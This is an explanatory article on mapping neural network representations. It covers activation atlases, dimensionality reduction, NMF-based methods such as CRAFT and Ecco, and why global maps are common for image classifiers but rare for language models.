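# Why global maps of model representations are common for image classifiers and rare for language models

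## What is a global map of a model's representations?

A global map of a model's representations is a compact description of how a neural network encodes many different inputs. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of stages, called layers. Training, rather than the network's builders, determines what the numbers represent, and the result is hard to interpret. To make a map, a researcher runs the network on thousands or millions of inputs, records the lists that the layers produce, and reduces them to something a person can understand, usually a two-dimensional picture or a short set of recurring patterns.

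An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one piece of input. A model's representation of an input is the way it encodes that input in these vectors. What counts as "one piece" differs between images and text.

### Where the vectors come from

Much of the early mapping work used InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier that sorts pictures into classes such as "streetcar" and "lemon". It won the 2014 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each layer consists of neurons, units that each compute one number, called an activation, which is high when the pattern the neuron responds to is present. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it runs the same neurons on every patch of the picture. The patches overlap, so each neuron runs hundreds of times per image, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*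 (2019) explains. The activations of all the neurons in a layer at one patch form an activation vector, perhaps 512 numbers long.

An image network produces one activation vector per image patch per layer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the neuron. An activation vector is a single column through this cube. Early layers of InceptionV1 respond to textures and simple patterns, middle layers to things like eyes, leaves and water, and the last layers to combinations close to the final classes. Each position in a later layer also covers a larger area of the image.

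A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models today are transformers, a type of network that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a series of additions. The model first looks up a starting vector for each token, the token's embedding. Every layer then reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After ℓ layers the vector for a token is

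x_ℓ = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + … + o_ℓ,

where x_0 is the embedding and each o is the output of one layer. This running vector is the residual stream. The layers alternate between two types. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's, and MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each token separately. At the end the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine what it is likely to write next.

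A transformer produces one activation vector per token per layer. The word "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence, but after a few layers its vector depends on the words before it, because attention has added information about a river or a loan. A vector from a middle layer therefore represents a token in its context, and the token alone may be a poor label for it.

Even a modest amount of text can produce millions of vectors. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, ran 64 passages from old books, each 2,048 tokens long, through LLaMA-7B, a fairly small model from Meta whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. They recorded the vectors at six points in each of its 32 blocks (a block is one attention layer plus one MLP layer, with some rescaling before each). This produced about 25 million vectors from text that would fit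 in a single thick novel.

### One output or the whole model

*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) divides explanations into local and global ones. A local explanation accounts for a model's output on one input, while a global explanation describes how the model arrives at its outputs in general.

An activation atlas, which arranges activation vectors from a million images in one picture, is a global explanation of a network. A saliency map is a local explanation because it covers a single input. For a photo that a network has labelled "labrador retriever", the map is a heatmap over the pixels, brightest where they contributed most to the label. It may show that the ears mattered in this photo, but it doesn't show how the network handles other photos. The same technique works on text, with words in place of pixels.

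Danilevsky and colleagues classified 50 papers, 46 of which offered local explanations. They had set out to review work that justifies individual predictions, and they note that the low count of global methods is unsurprising. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on reverse-engineering networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that local methods are motivated by wanting to know why a model made a given decision, and global methods by wanting to know how it solves a whole class of problems.

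A global map covers only the representations that its sample of inputs activates. An atlas made from ImageNet photographs, for example, leaves out anything the network could represent that those photographs never activate.

### Four ways to shorten a long vector

People cannot visualize points in 512 or 4,096 dimensions. Dimensionality reduction replaces these long vectors with much shorter ones. This always loses some information, and the methods differ mainly in which properties of the original vectors they try to preserve. Four methods recur in work on neural networks.

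**Principal component analysis (PCA)** preserves variance, the spread of the data. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, define it as a search for the direction along which the data vary most. If S is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, PCA finds the vector a of length 1 that maximizes a′Sa. This vector is an eigenvector of S, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue, the amount of stretching, equals the variance along it. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on.

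The four points (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4) have a mean of (2.5, 2.5). Each coordinate has a variance of 5/3, and their covariance is 4/3. The first principal component is the diagonal that runs up and to the right, with variance 3, and the second is the diagonal at right angles to it, with variance 1/3. Describing each point by one number, its position along the first diagonal, keeps 3 out of 3⅓, or 90% of the variance. Those positions are about −2.1, 0, 0 and 2.1. The points (2, 3) and (3, 2) get the same position because they differ only along the second diagonal, which PCA discarded.

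*Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) also gives an equivalent description of PCA, as finding the flat surface, here a line, with the smallest total squared distance between the points and their projections onto it. Either way, PCA treats directions with more spread as more important. Ning and colleagues caution that this can fail, because a network may rely heavily on a direction along which its vectors vary only a little.

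**Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF)** aims at parts. Stack n activation vectors of length d as the rows of a matrix A. NMF looks for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ UW, with no negative entry in U or W.

Each of the k rows of W is a component, which is a pattern across the d neurons. Each row of U holds the weights for one activation vector, which are the amounts of each component to add to rebuild that vector. Suppose the components are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). The activation vector (2, 2, 3) is the sum of the two, so its weights are (1, 1). The vector (4, 2, 0) is twice the first component, so its weights are (2, 0).

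NMF produces parts because it doesn't allow negative numbers. In PCA, a component can overshoot because another one can subtract the excess. NMF can only add components, so if a component includes a neuron that was silent on some input, using the component for that input adds activity that nothing can cancel. The fit therefore improves when each component holds only neurons that tend to be active together. On photographs of faces, NMF returns mouths, noses and other parts of the face, while the components from PCA look like distorted whole faces.

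NMF suits InceptionV1 because that network sets negative activations to zero. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that the non-negativity constraint makes the summary of the activations less efficient, but that the groups seem more independent and more meaningful than those found without it, an impression from use rather than a measurement. Plain NMF does not apply to a transformer's residual stream because its entries can be negative. A relaxed "semi-non-negative" version keeps the weights non-negative and lets the components take either sign. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) uses this version on the MLP layers of language models.

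**t-SNE**, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced, saves neighbourhoods. It gives every vector a place in a two- or three-dimensional picture, in roughly these steps:

1. For each pair of vectors, compute a probability that is high if the two are close together and nearly zero if they are far apart. A setting called perplexity, usually between 5 and 50, fixes roughly how many neighbours each vector has.
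2. Put one point on the page for each vector, and compute similar probabilities from the distances on the page.
3. Measure the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Nudge all the points in the direction that lowers the mismatch, and repeat until little changes.

t-SNE measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all pairs, where p comes from the original vectors and q from their positions on the page. This penalises separating two close neighbours (large p, small q) much more than placing two distant points side by side. t-SNE therefore tends to keep neighbours together but does not guarantee that long distances are preserved. Marchetti notes that there is no principled way to choose the perplexity.

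**UMAP** has a similar aim and starts from an explicit graph. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, presented it as a general method for dimension reduction as well as visualization, since its output can have any number of dimensions. According to *An Analytical Survey on Recent Trends in High Dimensional Data Visualization* (2021), UMAP links each vector to its k nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight. The weights depend on the local scale, so a vector in a sparse region still has neighbours, though they are further away. UMAP then makes the links mutual and looks for an arrangement of points on the page whose own graph matches the first as closely as possible, using cross-entropy to measure the mismatch. In practice, this pulls linked points together and pushes unlinked points apart. The user chooses the number of neighbours and how tightly points may pack. Ning and colleagues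 preferred UMAP to t-SNE, arguing that it keeps more of the large-scale arrangement.

Because the methods preserve different things, they can give different pictures of the same data. Jolliffe and Cadima ran PCA on nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first two components kept over 95% of the variance, and the plot showed a compact cluster that they took for one species. Marchetti ran t-SNE on the measurements, comparing teeth by the angle between their vectors, and got a ring with no evident clusters. The ring did not appear with ordinary straight-line distance. Eighty-eight points is very few for t-SNE, so the ring is not conclusive either. But keeping 95% of the variance evidently did not guarantee that the PCA plot had the right shape.

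### Layouts and factorisations

People put these algorithms to two uses, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

A layout arranges many activation vectors in a picture. Each point stands for one vector, and nearby points are meant to represent similar vectors. t-SNE and UMAP produce layouts, and so does PCA when someone plots the first two components against each other. A layout shows only which vectors are similar, and it distorts even that. The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP picture have no meaning, so rotating the picture loses no information. If a clump of points comes from patches of animal fur, the researcher learns that the network gives those patches similar vectors, but not whether it uses "fur" as a unit in its later computation.

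A factorisation writes many activation vectors as weighted sums of a small set of shared directions. NMF does this, and so does PCA when researchers are interested in the components themselves. Sharkey and colleagues describe the hope behind this practice, which is that structure in the activations corresponds to structure in the computation, so that the components would be the pieces the model computes with. This is a bolder claim than that some points cluster in a plot, and researchers can test it in a way that they can't test a cluster. They can subtract a component from an activation vector, let the network continue from there, and check whether the output changes as the component's supposed meaning implies.

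A factorisation of activations is a global map only when the vectors come from many inputs and the same set of components must describe all of them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* instead factorises the activations from one image at a time, and warns that the groups it finds for one image will not work for another.

In work on language models, a feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as the tense of a verb or the sentiment of a review. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activation vectors, but the field has no agreed formal definition of "feature", as Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge.

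A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. It increases the number of dimensions, whereas the four methods above usually reduce it. One dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4 had 16 million entries. That size makes sense if models store more features than they have dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

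Image classifiers and language models both produce millions of activation vectors, and the same algorithms can map either kind with small adjustments. Why, then, did these maps become a standard tool for image classifiers but not for language models?

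## How are image classifiers mapped?

Shan Carter and four colleagues introduced the activation atlas in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, using InceptionV1. It combines two techniques that researchers already had by 2018. The first turns the activation vectors from one photograph into pictures, patch by patch, which shows only how the network handles that photograph. The second, which Andrej Karpathy used in 2014, arranges many photographs so that those with similar vectors are side by side, and researchers then guess what the network was responding to.

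### Building an activation atlas

An atlas covers one layer of a network. The recipe has six steps:

1. Run one million randomly chosen images from ImageNet's training set through the network, as far as the chosen layer.
2. Keep the activation vector of one random patch from each image, avoiding the edges.
3. Use UMAP to lay out the million vectors in two dimensions.
4. Draw a grid over the layout and average the original, full-length vectors that fall in each cell.
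5. Construct a small image, or icon, that would produce roughly that average vector.
6. Label the cell with the class that its vectors most support.

The random position in step 2 avoids the bias of always taking the central patch, which would favour whatever tends to appear in the middle of photographs. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, where they reuse the sampling method. The averaging in step 4 reduces a million points to few enough cells for a person to look through, but it hides any variety within a cell.

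Step 5 uses feature inversion, the construction of an input that would produce a given activation vector. Many different images produce similar vectors, so no formula can reverse the network, and the input has to be found by search. Koop (2021), in a set of lecture slides, describes the search as starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the image using derivatives. Each pixel's derivative is the rate at which the match with the target vector would improve if that pixel became slightly brighter. The program changes all the pixels a little in the directions that improve the match, recomputes the derivatives and repeats. This works because brightness is continuous, so a small change to an image always produces another image.

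The program also needs a measure of how good the match is. If v is the target and h is the vector that the current image produces, Carter and colleagues maximise

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ,

which is the dot product of the two vectors multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose v is (1, 0). The vector (3, 3) has a dot product of 3 with v and the vector (2, 0) has only 2, so the dot product alone prefers (3, 3), even though half of that activity has nothing to do with the target. With n = 2 the scores become 1.5 and 2, and the vector that points the right way wins.

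Optimising raw pixels by gradient steps tends to produce noise, as Dey and colleagues found with InceptionV1. The usual remedy is to describe the image as a sum of waves and adjust the strength of each wave. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) note in *DORA* that this reduces the noise, and that the standard method also shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step. These random changes disrupt speckle patterns that depend on exact pixel positions but preserve features such as an eye or a leaf. An icon's appearance therefore depends partly on the target vector and partly on these constraints.

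The labels in step 6 come from attribution, an estimate of how much an activation vector pushes the network towards a given output. An image classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The attribution of vector h to class c is

h · ∇ₕ logit_c.

The second factor, the gradient, gives how fast the logit would rise if each neuron's activation increased. For example, if the activation vector is (2, 0, 1) and the gradient for "lemon" is (0.5, 3, −0.2), the attribution is 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The second neuron would raise the logit strongly if it were active, but its activation here is 0, so it contributes nothing.

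The atlas shows the average attribution over all the vectors in a cell. Attribution is reliable in the last layer before the output, because the logits depend linearly on that layer's activations. In earlier layers it is only a linear approximation of what the remaining layers do. In the early layers the attributions are tiny and the top classes fairly arbitrary, since a texture alone is weak evidence of what an object is.

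### What the atlas showed

In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads fill the top left corner. Below them come fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, then sand that blends into beaches and open water. Other regions show lettering, fruit sorted mostly by colour, and people. The network represents people even though very few ImageNet classes identify them. The attributions in that region point to things people use or wear, such as "flute" and "bow tie".

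Comparing layers gave a rough picture of how the network assembles a class. In the middle layer, sand and water occupy separate cells, each supporting "sandbar". In a later layer, a single icon combines them. For "fireboat", a middle layer has clusters for windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", and the water helps the network tell the two classes apart.

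Carter and colleagues made atlases restricted to two similar classes, plotting the vectors by how much more they supported one class than the other. In the atlas for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one icon looked like a shark's teeth and pink inner mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball. In the atlas for "snorkel" and "scuba diver", a round metallic icon had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive", apparently because the network used the same detector for air tanks. In the one for "frying pan" and "wok", noodles supported "wok" more.

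The team tested predictions based on these observations. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top class changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball". Noodles had a weaker effect on a frying pan, in line with their position nearer the middle of the plot.

Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the classification to the target class in about 2 in 5 images. When the team chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image, the rate rose to about 1 in 2. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the original patch wasn't working merely by covering up the whale.

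This is good evidence because a person looked at the map, predicted how the network would behave on altered photographs, and was often right. It supports the layout itself less. In the two-class plots, the horizontal axis is the difference in attribution and t-SNE only places similar icons near each other vertically, so the predictions depended mostly on attribution and inversion. The team also chose its examples, tested only one network, and warned that many icons yield no working patch. Patches that a computer optimises to fool a network succeed far more reliably.

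The article openly discusses other weaknesses. An atlas covers only what its sample activates, though 100,000 vectors were often enough. It also loses what the article calls compositionality. A network builds an activation vector by combining a few hundred neurons, and it can combine them in ways that no sampled image did, but the atlas shows only the combinations, not which neurons went into them. Atlases are also not aligned with each other, so similar features land in random places when the layer changes. Atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare, which makes them of little use for improving a model. The UMAP settings and the grid size can change the picture too. The team tried ordinary clustering instead and thought the resulting icons looked worse, but they judged this by eye.

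### From layouts to components

The article suggested that matrix factorisation might recover some of the lost compositionality. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had used it on single images a year earlier. Flattening a layer's cube of activations gives a matrix with one row per patch and one column per neuron, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then replaces the hundreds of columns with a few groups. Users can factorise the activations to summarise what the network detected, or the attributions to summarise what caused the output.

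Mapping many images requires components that stay the same across images. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) stacks the vectors from every patch of many images of one class and factorises them together. It computes the components W in A ≈ UW once, keeps them fixed, and finds new weights U for each new image. A component might correspond to a dog's ear or its mouth.

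They worked at the last layer of patches, where the mathematics is simple. Many classifiers average the activation vectors over all patches there and multiply the result by a list of class weights w_c. If R is the part of the activations that the components miss, the class score is

logit_c = ū W w_c + r̄ w_c + b_c,

where ū and r̄ are averages over the patches and b_c is a constant. The product W w_c contains one number per component, which is the amount that one unit of that component adds to the score. So the score splits exactly into a contribution from each component plus a remainder, and the size of the remainder shows how much the explanation leaves out.

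An earlier method, ACE (Ghorbani and colleagues, 2019), cut images into segments and clustered them, but the network's prediction couldn't easily be recovered from the clusters. Zhang and colleagues could put the simplified activations UW back into the network and check whether its prediction changed. They did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in ResNet50, another convolutional classifier, and for 200 bird classes in a second dataset, with 5 to 50 components per class. PCA reproduced the original predictions best, NMF came close, and clustering was worst. With 30 or more components, PCA and NMF reduced accuracy by 2 to 5%.

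The methods ranked differently when tested with people. In an online study completed by 157 participants, each person saw an image with one component highlighted and had to match that component to one of five sets of example images, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
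| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. On ImageNet, participants who saw PCA components were about as confident as those who saw NMF components, even with ResNet50, where the PCA group was right half as often. Evidently, people's confidence that they understand a component is a poor measure of their understanding.

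### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) keeps the factorisation but changes most of the other steps. It starts with all the images that the model assigns to a class, including those it assigns wrongly, because leaving those out would hide the mistakes that a user may most want to understand. It cuts random crops from these images, enlarges each crop to full size, runs it through the network and averages the activations over the crop. It then factorises the averaged activations with NMF. For "chain saw" in a ResNet, the components seemed to be the engine and the blade, along with several things that are not parts of a chainsaw: a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

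A component that looks incoherent may be a mixture of concepts. Near the output, a classifier represents all the images of a class similarly, so concepts that were separate in earlier layers merge. CRAFT therefore takes the 10% of crops with the highest weight on a component and factorises them again at an earlier layer, which splits the component into sub-components. A user can repeat this step to build a small hierarchy for each class.

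The components that make sense to a person may not be the ones that affect the output, so CRAFT also measures importance. It multiplies the weight of each component by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the output Y. It does this many times. The importance of component i is its total Sobol index,

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except the ith)] / Var(Y),

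which is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every other multiplier is held still. If the output were simply 3m₁ + m₂, for two independent multipliers, the variances would be in the ratio 9 to 1 and the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. Unlike a gradient, the index reflects large changes to a component, including removing it, and it also counts the component's interactions with others.

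Finally, CRAFT traces each component back to the pixels that triggered it, which adds a local explanation to the global one. For example, a ResNet50 labelled a picture of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A conventional heatmap showed only where the important pixels were. CRAFT identified the two most influential components as dirt, which is common in photographs of the class "shovel", and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow.

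Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's decisions on new images. The score is participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had no explanation, so 1 means no benefit. In a task with huskies and wolves, where the model had a bias to discover, CRAFT scored 1.53, the best heatmap method 1.34 and ACE 1.15. CRAFT's global components scored 1.38 without the local maps, so most of its lead over heatmaps came from combining the two. On images of leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15, barely above the best heatmap method at 1.13. On two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, so people did worse with its explanations than with none, and no other method helped either.

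In a separate experiment, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople tried to find the odd one out among five image crops, four of which shared a component. Experts succeeded 70% of the time and laypeople 61%. When the four crops shared a sub-component instead, the rates were 75% and 67%, though only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with a sub-component or with its parent component, both groups chose the sub-component about three-quarters of the time.

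To test faithfulness, the team removed components from the activations in order of importance, or added them back, and measured how the class score changed. Over more than 100,000 images, the score changed faster when they ranked the components by Sobol index than when they used an older gradient-based ranking. This supports the ranking but doesn't establish that the network computes with these components, since some other set of directions might do as well or better.

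### Are components better than single neurons?

An alternative to factorisation is to examine neurons one by one, as much early work did. Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared the two approaches on AlexNet, an older image classifier, in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025). In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance, while 2,782 neurons are needed to account for the same share. PCA chooses its components to capture as much variance as possible, so fewer components than neurons were bound to be needed, but the size of the gap shows how widely the network spreads its information across neurons.

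They also deleted components or neurons in order of variance and measured how much worse AlexNet became at classifying images. In most layers, deleting the leading components did more damage than deleting the leading neurons. That is better evidence, though each leading component also carries more of the activity than any neuron does. In a study, 22 participants saw two strips of images for each direction, one in order and one shuffled, and had to pick the one that changed smoothly. In every layer, they did better on average with principal components than with neurons.

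The choice of algorithm also matters. Dey and colleagues (2020) built an artificial layer of stripe detectors that varied only in stripe width, angle, and the order of light and dark. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, recovered all three properties. PCA missed the angle, and NMF recovered none, perhaps because its components cannot run from negative to positive. NMF's good results with object parts in late layers may therefore not carry over to properties that vary continuously.

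### What vision researchers use now

The results so far, apart from the AlexNet comparison, are several years old. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) covers more than thirty methods for linking human concepts to a network's internal vectors, mainly in computer vision. Some methods map things other than patches. Bykov and colleagues compare neurons by how they respond to the inputs that activate them most, and look for outliers. In popular vision models, the outliers often responded to things that should be irrelevant, such as watermarks.

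CRAFT is still in use. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) compared CRAFT's components with single neurons in experiments that recruited 481 people. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a neuron or component and nine that did not, then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the first group. For ResNet50, they chose correctly 83.5% of the time for components and 78.8% for neurons, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

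Some of those trials were too easy. If all the contrasting photographs show monkeys, a participant can reject the new photograph with a monkey in it. When Colin and colleagues matched the categories of the two groups, the gap widened to 85.1% against 76.2%. In VGG16, an older network, the scores were 81.5% and 77.1%. Components had a larger advantage in deeper layers.

For each neuron, Colin and colleagues factorised the activations from the 300 images that excited it most and kept one of the ten resulting components. These components do not form a map of the whole network, and the researchers leave the factorisation of full layers to future work.

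Researchers also apply sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to vision models. Colin and colleagues cite several papers from 2025 that use or improve SAEs, including one on large vision models. They preferred NMF for their experiments because it is more stable and less sensitive to its settings, and because an SAE can learn directions with negative entries, which a layer without negative activations can never produce. Other research still studies single neurons. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) evaluates explanations of what makes individual neurons fire. Colin and colleagues' experiments don't use the atlas's two-dimensional layout, and they show people photographs instead of synthetic icons.

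### What the methods rely on

Both the atlas and the factorisations depend on properties of image classifiers that are easy to take for granted.

A convolutional network runs the same neurons on every patch of an image, so the 200th number in an activation vector measures the same thing in the corner of one photograph as in the centre of another. It therefore makes sense to average the two vectors or describe them with the same components.

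NMF requires non-negative activations, and with these, zero naturally means that a pattern is absent. Colin and colleagues chose convolutional networks partly for this reason, but in ResNet50 they had to replace the neurons they first selected with matching ones whose outputs are never negative.

ImageNet's fixed list of 1,000 classes supplies the labels on the atlas and the scores for attribution. Zhang's and Fel's methods usually factorise one class at a time, so ten or twenty components can cover much of each class. A map of the entire network would need a thousand such factorisations, or a single one with far more components.

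**Inputs that people can take in at a glance.** A person can scan hundreds of icons in a few minutes and notice that one resembles both a shark's mouth and a baseball. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that images are the natural symbols for what an image network has learned, and that words would lose detail. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in droopiness, length and surroundings, and English has no convenient names for them. Making icons also requires an input that a program can adjust in small steps. Dey and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their method could extend to language models if someone had a way to optimise an input until it reproduced a given activation vector.

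## How rare are such maps for language models, and is software the reason?

Two reviews give an idea of how rare global maps are for language models, though neither counted them.

The 2020 survey by Danilevsky and colleagues covered seven years of the main conferences on language processing and counted 46 local papers and 4 global ones. That split doesn't measure how rare maps were, because the survey excluded work meant to help people understand a model's behaviour in general, which is the purpose of an atlas. Of the four global papers, two scored the importance of text features, one learned rules for negation, and one learned a taxonomy to make a network's embeddings easier to interpret. The taxonomy comes closest to a map, but none of the four laid out or factorised activation vectors. The most common technique, used in 29 of the 50 papers, was to score parts of the input and highlight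 the important ones.

Sharkey and colleagues write that PCA and NMF are no longer the main ways to decompose language models, and that the most popular approach is now sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes the SAE. This is the judgement of specialists, not a count. Their NMF examples date from 2018 to 2021 and concern image networks. Their PCA examples include 2024 work on language models, such as a study in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark plotted a model's vectors for true and false statements. A plot like that helps with one question about a model and isn't meant to cover the rest.

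SAEs, however, are global. Researchers train an SAE on activation vectors from a large amount of text, and it factorises all of them using the same set of directions. There can be millions of directions, too many for anyone to look through, and Sharkey and colleagues note that the method doesn't explain how they are arranged relative to each other. So there is plenty of global research on language models, but little of it produces a description short enough for a person to take in.

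### Maps of words and word senses

Although global maps of language models are rare, plots of text vectors are common. Before transformers, language software commonly used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. By the early 2010s researchers were plotting these with t-SNE, and the plots typically put months near other months and countries near other countries. In 2016 Google released the Embedding Projector, a browser tool that lets people explore their own vectors with PCA or t-SNE. But because a word embedding is the same in every sentence, a map of word embeddings can't show what a model does with context.

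Andy Coenen, Emily Reif and colleagues mapped a word's vectors across different sentences in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), using BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. When a user types a word, their tool finds 1,000 sentences that contain it, runs them through BERT, and uses UMAP to lay out the word's activation vectors from a chosen layer. The map for "die" has three separate clusters: the German article, the verb, and the singular of "dice".

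This is close to the first three steps of the atlas recipe, with sentences in place of photographs. It shows that the layout step works on a transformer and can reveal something about it. But each picture covers a single word, and separate pictures for all of the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary would not show how the words relate to each other.

People are still interested in such pictures. Ren, Hohman and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Atlas*, describe two-dimensional projections of embeddings as popular for visualizing both datasets and models. They built their tool because existing ones were awkward to load data into and struggled with large collections. InfoQ (2025) reports that Apple's Embedding Atlas runs UMAP in the browser, labels regions automatically and handles millions of points. People can use it to compare two training runs of a model, but they can also use the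 same kind of picture to sort documents, in which case they are studying the documents and using the model only to measure them.

Two-dimensional maps of text vectors are therefore common as figures, but researchers rarely use them to inspect a whole model. Doing so would mean sampling tokens from all kinds of text, laying out or factorising a layer's vectors for those tokens, and studying the result to learn how the model works.

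### What a researcher could download

One possible explanation is that vision researchers had better tools, and at first they did. Carter and colleagues released notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable code, when they published the atlas in March 2019. Anyone could run them in a browser with one click, according to Google's announcement of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. The notebooks relied on Lucid, a free library that could already turn activation vectors into icons.

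In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website with pictures of every significant layer and neuron in a set of well-known vision models (InfoQ, 2020). The announcement, OpenAI's *Microscope*, gives the number of models as both eight and nine. According to the announcement, visualizing a network systematically can take hundreds of hours of GPU time, and the website cut the time needed to check an idea about a neuron from minutes to seconds. Microscope was a catalogue of neurons, so it did not provide ready-made atlases.

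Tools for text arrived soon after. *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, a 2020 paper from Google Research, introduced a program that combined saliency maps and other local explanations with views of a whole dataset, including its embedding space. The program now also covers images and tables, and its current page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, lists embedding visualization among its built-in features. Ecco, a library that Jay Alammar started in November 2020, brought NMF to language models.

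Records from 2025 on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, allow a rough comparison of Lucid, LIT and Ecco. Stars are bookmarks that users of GitHub, which hosts the code, give to projects they like.

| Library | Made for | Started | Last recorded change | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid | image networks | January 2018 | February 2023, now archived | 4,683 |
| LIT | language models at first | 2020 | May 2025 | 3,544 |
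| Ecco | language models | November 2020 | August 2024 | 2,024 |

The image tools are out of date. Lucid doesn't support version 2 of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and its instructions are to switch back to version 1 with a special command. Colab, the service that runs the notebooks, no longer accepts that command, according to a reply in the forum thread *How to run old version tensorflow notebook on Google colab*. The one-click atlas therefore no longer works as its makers intended. Lucent, a version of Lucid for the rival software PyTorch, is "pre-alpha" by its own description. Ecco is hardly more finished, since it is listed as an alpha release that is not ready for production.

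Garde, Kran and Barez (2023) still complained in *DeepDecipher* that methods for studying large language models were hard to implement and that accessible tools for analysing their internals were lacking. In response, they built an interface for looking up individual MLP neurons. By then researchers could also use TransformerLens, a library Neel Nanda released in 2022, which loads open language models and saves any activations the user asks for. Collecting activations is the first step in making an atlas, and UMAP, the package that produces the layout, works on any vectors.

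Neuronpedia is the nearest equivalent of Microscope for language models. It began as a game. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, its makers dropped the game in early 2024 to focus on supporting interpretability researchers, and later made the code open source. Recent additions include graphs of how a small Qwen model's components combine to produce an output, and pages on the neurons of an experimental OpenAI model that writes Python code. These tools help researchers study particular neurons, features and outputs in detail.

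These tools existed by about 2022, but global maps did not become common afterwards, so a lack of software was probably not the main obstacle. Software also tends to follow researchers' interests, as Neuronpedia's change of direction shows, so low demand may partly explain the shortage of atlas tools for text. The text software does have one gap, though. Lucid could turn an averaged activation vector into a picture, but none of these text tools offers a standard way to turn one into something readable.

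### How Ecco factorises a language model

Ecco is the most direct attempt to bring the image methods to text. Alammar's *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models* (2020) took the idea of using NMF from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Alammar had first tried PCA but found negative values in the components of neuron activity hard to interpret.

Ecco has other tools for examining the residual stream, but its factorisation works only on neurons in the MLP layers. Most of Alammar's examples use DistilGPT2, a reduced version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Each of its six MLP layers expands a token's vector into the activations of 3,072 neurons and then converts them back, so the model has 18,432 of these neurons in all. Ecco's *NMF* documentation includes the code, which goes through these steps:

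1. Run a text through the model and record each neuron's activation for each token.
2. Join the layers end to end, so that every token has a single vector of 18,432 numbers. The user can also pick particular layers.
3. Replace negative activations with zero. GPT-2's neurons can have slightly negative activations, which NMF does not allow.
4. Factorise the result as A ≈ UW, where each row of A is one token. The default is ten components.
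5. Draw a small graph for each row of the transposed U, showing how strongly that component is present in each successive token.

The code never uses more components than there are tokens. If the numbers were equal, each token could be its own component, and the factorisation would be perfect but useless. Joining the layers in step 2 lets a component include neurons from several layers, which an activation atlas cannot show because it covers one layer at a time.

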